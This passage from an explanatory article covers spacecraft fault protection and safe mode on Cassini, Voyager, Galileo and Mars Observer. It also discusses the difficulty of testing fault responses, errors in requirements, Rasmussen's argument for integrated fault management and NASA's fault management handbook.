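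They needed to, because a large course correction was due late the next day. *Update on Cassini's safing situation* (Lakdawalla, 2007) describes how the team carried it out before the recovery was complete. With no sequence running, they sent commands directly to set up and finish the burn. Safing had turned off the reaction wheels, which Cassini normally used for one of the two turns before a main engine burn, so the thrusters did both. The engine fired for 83.4 seconds and changed the spacecraft's speed by 13.48 metres per second.

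On 14 September the team switched back to the original amplifier, which worked normally. The instruments and the regular sequence were running again on the 16th, four days after the strike. Safe mode protected the hardware, but keeping the spacecraft on its path required people to send commands within about a day, not two weeks.

Cassini entered safe mode again on 2 November 2010. It stopped sending science data and transmitted only information about its condition. JPL did not yet know the cause when it announced the event, but said the spacecraft had responded as intended. Full operations were unlikely to resume before a flyby of the moon Titan on 11 November, but 53 more Titan flybys were planned.

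This was Cassini's sixth safing since launch and only its second at Saturn. The mission continued until 2017, so the whole flight had at least six. Galileo had many more, but over half of them came from resets in the command computer, and Cassini had no rotating bearing like Galileo's. The totals are therefore a poor guide to which spacecraft had better fault protection.

### The ageing Voyagers

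The two Voyagers lose about 4 watts of power each year as their plutonium decays, so a small disturbance can now overload the supply. On 25 January 2020, Voyager 2 failed to make a routine full rotation to calibrate its magnetic field instrument, and it entered a low-power mode. *NASA Recovers Function on Voyager 2 Spacecraft After Minor Glitch* (Scharping, 2020) reported that NASA did not yet know why. By 28 January, engineers had turned off one of the high-power systems and turned the instruments back on, though they were not yet taking data (SciTechDaily). Even simple steps were slow because a command and its reply took 34 hours in total (NASA, *Voyager 2 engineers working to restore normal operations*, 2020).

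In 2022, Voyager 1's attitude control computer was sending invalid data, some of it apparently random, although the antenna still pointed accurately at Earth. I-Connect007 reported that the problem had not triggered any fault protection. The lack of a response did no obvious harm, since safing would have stopped a spacecraft that was otherwise working. However, a list of fault protection activations leaves out faults like this one, which the monitors missed.

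In 2023 engineers gave up some protection on Voyager 2 to keep its science going, by letting the spacecraft use a small reserve of power set aside for an onboard safety mechanism. NASA expected this to postpone the shutdown of an instrument from that year to 2026. The trade seems reasonable for a spacecraft near the end of its life, since the reserve is of little value once there is too little power to run the instruments.

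Voyager 1's fault protection apparently switched off the spacecraft's main transmitter in October 2024 and turned on a much weaker one. Engineers regained contact on 24 October, but at Voyager 1's distance from Earth the weaker signal could not deliver science data or details of the spacecraft's condition. They turned the main transmitter back on in November and, according to NASA, resumed collecting science data in the week of 18 November.

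Voyager 1's power fell unexpectedly after a routine manoeuvre in 2026, raising the risk of automatic shutdowns, according to heise online's *NASA shuts down another instrument on the first Voyager probe*. On 17 April engineers turned off an instrument that measured charged particles, rather than let the automatic system choose what to shut down. Later that year they switched from three devices on each spacecraft to alternatives that used less power. They had to make all three swaps at once to save power without letting the spacecraft get too cold.

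The latest known activation came in October 2026. No signal from Voyager 1 was detected during scheduled contacts on 18 and 19 October, but the signal returned on the 20th, before engineers had sent any corrective commands. JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026) reported that one group of thrusters had gone offline and the backups had turned on, a swap the software makes when it detects a problem with the active group. JPL was still investigating whether and how the swap explained the loss of signal.

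On 14 November, Voyager 1 stopped sending data again, though its carrier signal still reached Earth. NASA had not reported this as a fault protection response. Engineers were checking for a link with the October event, according to Jspace News' *Voyager 1 passed one light-day amid a data outage* (2026). They had still not found the cause by NASA's 27 November update, described in Tangermann's *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (2026). By then, sending a command and receiving the reply took two days.

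### The causes against the rules

The table sorts the main cases by cause and compares them with JPL's 1995 rules, which came after most of Galileo's resets and long after Voyager's launch. Galileo's 1990 safing appears twice because it needed both a software weakness and a decision to send commands in the wrong state.

| Cause | Cases | What the 1995 rules required |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | Voyager 2 receivers (1978); Galileo memory cell (1994); Cassini regulator (1997) | Protection against single failures, unless the project exempted one as improbable, as Cassini's did |
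| Transient | Voyager 2 gyro readings (1977); Galileo computer resets (from 1991); Cassini power switch (2007) | Protection against real faults, and no danger to the mission from false alarms |
| Operator or sequence error | Galileo calibration (1990), turn (January 1996) and delayed commands (August 1996) | No onboard protection |
| Design error | Galileo pointing software (1990); telemetry gap during safing (May 1991) | Usually no onboard protection |
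| Cause unknown when reported | Cassini (2010); Voyager 2 (2020); Voyager 1 (2024 and October 2026) | Depends on the cause |

Permanent hardware failures, the main reason for carrying spare units, account for only a few of these cases. Transients triggered most of the activations with a known cause, mainly because one bearing on Galileo kept producing them. The rule that false alarms must be harmless therefore mattered a great deal. On Galileo, the response to a momentary signal left the hardware intact but could take weeks to undo.

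Safing also handled errors that the rules did not require it to cover. In 1990 and 1996, Galileo's monitors reacted to the effects of unsuitable commands and put the spacecraft in a safe state. The monitors could not correct a flaw in the response itself, such as the missing telemetry in May 1991, which engineers had to work around from Earth.

The assumption that the backup would be healthy proved less reliable. Voyager 2's second receiver was already damaged when the mission needed it, and Galileo's two command strings reset together in 1998. Galileo resumed its sequences within about two weeks, but Voyager 2 never regained a spare receiver.

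## Why are the responses hard to test, and what did JPL learn about their complexity?

Galileo's software tried to point the spacecraft by the stars without a star reference, and its telemetry was lost when a particular computer string shut down. Each weakness appeared only under a certain combination of events and settings, and engineers cannot test every combination.

JPL wanted fault protection to work in every possible configuration, but there can be too many cases to test. Suppose a spacecraft has 50 possible faults and ten units with a backup. Either member of each pair may be in use, which gives 2^10, or 1,024, configurations. If a fault can occur in any of five mission phases, and at ten distinct moments in each, there are 50 × 1,024 × 5 × 10 = 2,560,000 cases. Testing them all at one an hour, day and night, would take about 292 years, and they include only single faults.

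Engineers shorten the list of test cases by arguing that many are equivalent. For example, a failed heater probably has the same effect whichever transmitter is on. This reasoning can't account for an interaction that nobody thought of, so engineers may skip the case that would reveal it.

Engineers also can't break flight hardware to see what happens, for example by short-circuiting one of Cassini's generators or jamming a thruster valve shortly before launch. Instead, they simulate failures in tests, a method called fault injection.

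### The Cassini attitude control tests

JPL tested Cassini's attitude control on test beds that connected the flight software to a simulated spacecraft. The computer's commands changed the simulated motion, which changed the sensor readings sent back to the computer. Test equipment supplied artificial star fields, Sun sensor voltages and gyro signals. One test bed was entirely software, while others included real flight equipment.

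JPL did not have enough of that equipment for all its test beds. *Evaluation of Assembly Simulators Used in Closed Loop Attitude Control System Testing* (Bunn, 1997) explains that up to three hardware test beds ran at once. Simulators replaced the reaction wheels, the gyro unit and the actuators that steer the main engines, partly because the real units were expensive. Bunn, who built the reaction wheel simulator, compared its behaviour with that of a real wheel. Early decisions about how the simulators connected to the flight hardware had limited how closely they could imitate the real units, but the team overcame the difficulties and met its testing requirements.

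JPL ran more than 500 tests of the attitude control software before launch, according to *Introduction to complex fault protection software testing* (Johnson, 1998). The team first defined which failures the test beds had to be able to inject, then tested in several phases, each with its own goals. They wanted to make sure the design could withstand any single fault, as JPL's rules required. The software also turned out to handle many double faults, which went beyond the requirement, but the number it did not handle is unknown.

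Even if the software had passed 500 randomly chosen cases, engineers could have been 95 percent confident only that it would fail in fewer than about 0.6 percent of all cases. In the example above, that would still allow some 15,000 failures. JPL presumably chose its cases for their likelihood or danger, which is a better way to find the problems engineers expect but gives no such limit on other failures. NASA (2009), a study of flight software complexity led by JPL's Daniel Dvorak, recommended adding randomised tests for this reason.

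Simulated tests also can't expose a mistaken assumption that the test bed and the flight software share, so the software will pass every test and then fail in space. Robert Rasmussen, the JPL engineer who had been responsible for Cassini's attitude control, described this weakness in *GN&C Fault Protection Fundamentals* (2008), a paper on guidance, navigation and control that NASA included in the study. One of Cassini's first two safings involved a misaligned backup star sensor, and a test bed would reproduce that problem only if someone had thought to misalign the simulated sensor.

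### Errors in the requirements

A test usually compares the software with its written requirements. If the requirements are wrong, code that meets them will do the wrong thing and still pass.

JPL's Robyn Lutz found that this was a common source of dangerous errors. In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) examined 387 software errors found during integration and system testing of Voyager and Galileo. Of these, 209 (54 percent) could have had significant or catastrophic effects, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo.

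The dangerous errors arose mainly because the documented requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed to work properly, or because developers misunderstood how their software connected with the rest of the system. Both causes matter a great deal for fault protection, which has to deal with almost every part of the spacecraft. However, Lutz's counts also cover other software.

The results partly vindicate JPL's testing, since engineers found all these errors before launch. But they found them while assembling the spacecraft, long after writing the requirements, when corrections are expensive. NASA cited a 1981 survey of large software projects in which fixing a problem during operation cost 20 to 100 times as much as fixing it while defining the requirements.

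In the 1990s, researchers therefore tried formal analysis on the requirements for Cassini's system fault protection while the project was still developing the software. They worked from about 85 pages, including the requirements for putting the spacecraft into a known safe state. In formal analysis, engineers restate prose requirements in mathematical logic and try to prove that certain properties follow. They might try to prove that every path through safe mode ends with a working receiver switched on. If a requirement leaves out a case, the proof fails at that point, so engineers can find the gap before anyone writes code.

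A related method, model checking, has a computer explore every state that a simplified model of the system can reach. A computer can check the 2,560,000 cases that would take centuries on a test bed if each one is simple enough. The simplification is also the method's main limit, because a model that leaves out a gyro's warm-up time can't reveal a response that uses the gyro too soon. Formal methods can find contradictions and missing cases in a design, but engineers still need real hardware to check whether the model is right.

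### Failed switchovers and Mars Observer

JPL's experience, including the failed switchovers it admitted to in 1995, gave it reason to distrust designs that looked safe on paper. JPL thought a systematic search of the designs could have predicted these failures. Engineers would trace every circuit connecting the primary and backup units and check that no possible failure of a part could damage the backup or block the switch. This would catch a wiring flaw, but not a defective part in a unit that is normally off, like the capacitor in Voyager 2's backup receiver.

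The fault protection on Mars Observer, a JPL-managed orbiter that NASA lost in 1993, had more basic problems. NASA's *Mars Observer Attitude Control Fault Protection* (1994) reported that no one had tested the fault protection software on the flight spacecraft before launch. The protection also lacked a top-down design, and most of it managed individual pairs of redundant units. NASA advised later projects to ensure that their software would also detect and correct a large attitude error, whatever its cause.

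A lesson in JPL's *Spacecraft Lessons Learned Reporting System* (1995) describes how Mars Observer reused fault management algorithms from the Defense Meteorological Satellite Program, a series of military weather satellites in Earth orbit. The project had not fully understood the algorithms. JPL recommended that engineers review the differences between the old and new uses of any inherited design, and repeat the review whenever the mission changes significantly.

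Engineers never recovered Mars Observer, so they had to investigate with simulations. NASA's *Mars Observer Inappropriate Fault Protection Response Following Contingency Mode Entry* (1994) describes what would have happened if the propulsion system had leaked. The escaping propellant would have set the spacecraft spinning, perhaps fast enough to cut off its transmissions and exceed the highest rate its gyros could measure. The spacecraft needed to shed its excess angular momentum to stop the spin, but its fault protection would have blocked every attempt.

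The simulations revealed a harmful response that engineers could have found before launch if they had thought to simulate a spinning spacecraft with overloaded gyros. The simulations do not establish that fault protection caused the loss of Mars Observer, because the leak was a hypothesis and such a leak might have ended the mission anyway. NASA advised making sure that fault protection acts properly in any spacecraft state.

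Test equipment remains useful after launch. When Voyager 2 suffered two faults that could have ended its mission, engineers worked out how to recover by trying solutions on spare hardware. NASA's *In-Flight Spacecraft Fault Recovery* (1993) therefore advised projects to keep a test bed of spare hardware that works the same way as the spacecraft. Galileo's team had a complete set for attitude control, but Cassini's lacked three assemblies, and Bunn pointed out that after launch the team would depend entirely on simulators for them. This saved money on hardware, but a simulator might behave differently from the real unit while engineers were investigating an unfamiliar fault.

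### Rasmussen's case against add-on protection

Rasmussen thought the problem arose because projects designed a spacecraft for normal operation and then added fault protection as a separate layer, so better testing and programming alone would not solve it. A separate team usually wrote the monitors and responses and had few other tools, so it improvised a solution for each awkward case. As these solutions accumulated, the system became too complicated to understand or test thoroughly. At worst, fault protection could make the spacecraft less reliable, which Rasmussen called "the dangerous irony of unsafe fault protection."

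Rasmussen gave the example of pressurising a propulsion system. After a valve opens, the pressure needs time to settle before the next step. Often the sequence allows for this only by leaving a gap between two timed commands, and nothing on board records the reason for the gap. If a fault response interrupts the sequence, the software can't safely resume it because the timing no longer applies. Starting again may not work either, because the pressure has changed, so engineers have to write special recovery logic.

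Persistence filters lose information in a similar way. Engineers may lengthen a filter for any of several reasons, and later engineers can't tell from the final number which one applied. A longer filter might have prevented Voyager 2's needless gyro swaps at launch, but it would also have slowed protection if a gyro had actually failed.

Rasmussen wanted a single control system to handle both normal operation and faults. It would continually estimate the spacecraft's state, including the health of its equipment, and compare the evidence with a model of how the spacecraft behaves. Engineers would give it goals instead of commands. A command to open a valve doesn't specify how long the valve must stay open, so the software has no basis for rejecting another command that closes it a minute later. Given the goal of keeping the valve open until the burn ends, the software can reject the conflicting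 command and try to reopen the valve if it closes by itself.

This approach also separates two kinds of error that monitors often fail to distinguish. If the antenna points two degrees away from Earth, the spacecraft is failing to meet a goal and needs to act. A gyro reading that differs from the prediction may mean that the software's estimate of the spacecraft's state is wrong, so the software should diagnose the difference before acting. Cassini's attitude control monitors already compared predicted with measured motion, so part of the idea was familiar at JPL.

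One objection to combining normal control and fault protection in a single system is that both may fail together if they depend on the same faulty model. A crude monitor with a fixed limit might still detect the result. Rasmussen's answer was that the software should detect when its model no longer explains the evidence, and then become more cautious. That is sensible, but hard to guarantee for faults the designers haven't imagined.

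Software of this kind flew in 1999, when the Remote Agent experiment on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe used models of the spacecraft's components to identify the most probable faults and plan a series of steps to deal with them. Ten years later, NASA thought the most likely reason missions had not adopted the technology was that people saw it as risky, since few engineers were trained in that sort of modelling. A single experiment couldn't settle whether the technology would be more reliable than ordinary fault protection over a long mission. Rasmussen based his case mainly on control theory and on recurring problems in existing projects.

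### Late testing and the NASA handbook

*The Development of NASA's Fault Management Handbook* (Fesq, 2011) attributes cost overruns and delays on multiple missions between 2006 and 2008 to fault management, NASA's wider term for much the same work as JPL's fault protection. NASA responded with a workshop in New Orleans in April 2008, which drew more than 100 people from 31 organisations.

Some of the lateness is hard to avoid. Engineers can test a radio as soon as they have one, but they can't test a response that involves the radio, the power supply and attitude control until all three work. NASA observed that fault protection would therefore attract attention in the months before launch even if it were no more complex than other software. An overrun at that stage may result from problems that began elsewhere.

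The workshop participants nevertheless thought that projects were making things worse. Fesq said teams often didn't address faults until the normal design was fairly stable, and then patched it. The workshop recommended that fault management be "dyed into" the design instead of "painted on", and that projects provide enough test beds and be sceptical of claims that an inherited design will save work. In a survey for NASA's complexity study, JPL's Kevin Barltrop similarly concluded that engineers were reusing earlier designs without examining the assumptions behind them. Mars Observer's team had done the same 15 years before.

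NASA also commissioned a handbook to establish common terms and methods. The team delivered a first version in July 2011, and the second draft of NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012) recommended designing normal and faulty behaviour together, much as Rasmussen had urged. Its cover carried a warning not to use it before approval, but Fitz (2017), in *Technical Reference Suite Addressing Challenges of Providing Assurance for Fault Management*, called the handbook NASA's central authority on the field's terminology.

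According to Fesq, the chapter on design and architecture was the hardest to write. The team agreed that engineers must plan fault management from the beginning, but also that no one approach suits every mission. The overruns also continued. About 115 people attended a second workshop in April 2012. In *Reflections on NASA's 2012 Fault Management Workshop*, Fesq reported that several missions had recently run over budget and schedule while testing their detections and responses.

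### The case for simple safing

Instead of making fault protection more capable, engineers can have it do less. If every serious fault leads to the same safe state, as with Cassini's shared safe mode, they have fewer separate recoveries to test. In the earlier example, there would still be 1,024 starting configurations, but all of them would lead to the same safe state.

NASA made a similar choice when planning LISA, a set of three spacecraft for detecting gravitational waves. Engineers used onboard autonomy mostly to keep the spacecraft healthy and left management of the group to people on the ground. NASA said that managing the group on board would have made the software much larger and more complex.

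The flight record supports this approach. Galileo recovered from more than 20 unplanned safings, including several with causes its designers had not foreseen. The spacecraft only had to detect that something was wrong and survive until engineers found the cause.

Simple safing, however, moves some of the complexity to the ground. NASA warned that operational workarounds are a continuing cost and increase the risk of human error as they accumulate. Every later Galileo operator, for instance, had to remember that the "earth vector" was mislabelled. Safing also works poorly when time is short. Galileo missed its last close look at Io because of safing, and in 2007 Cassini's team had about a day to prepare a course correction by hand.

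Rasmussen listed safing among several methods that work well if engineers choose them properly and understand how their effects spread through the spacecraft. He objected to treating fault protection as finished once each monitor and response had passed its test. In particular, he criticized ignoring anything after the first fault, older faults that had stayed hidden, and operator mistakes.

JPL's current *Design Principles* are closer to his position on all three points than the 1995 practice was, at least for larger missions. But JPL still uses safing and relies on people to diagnose the fault before normal operations resume.
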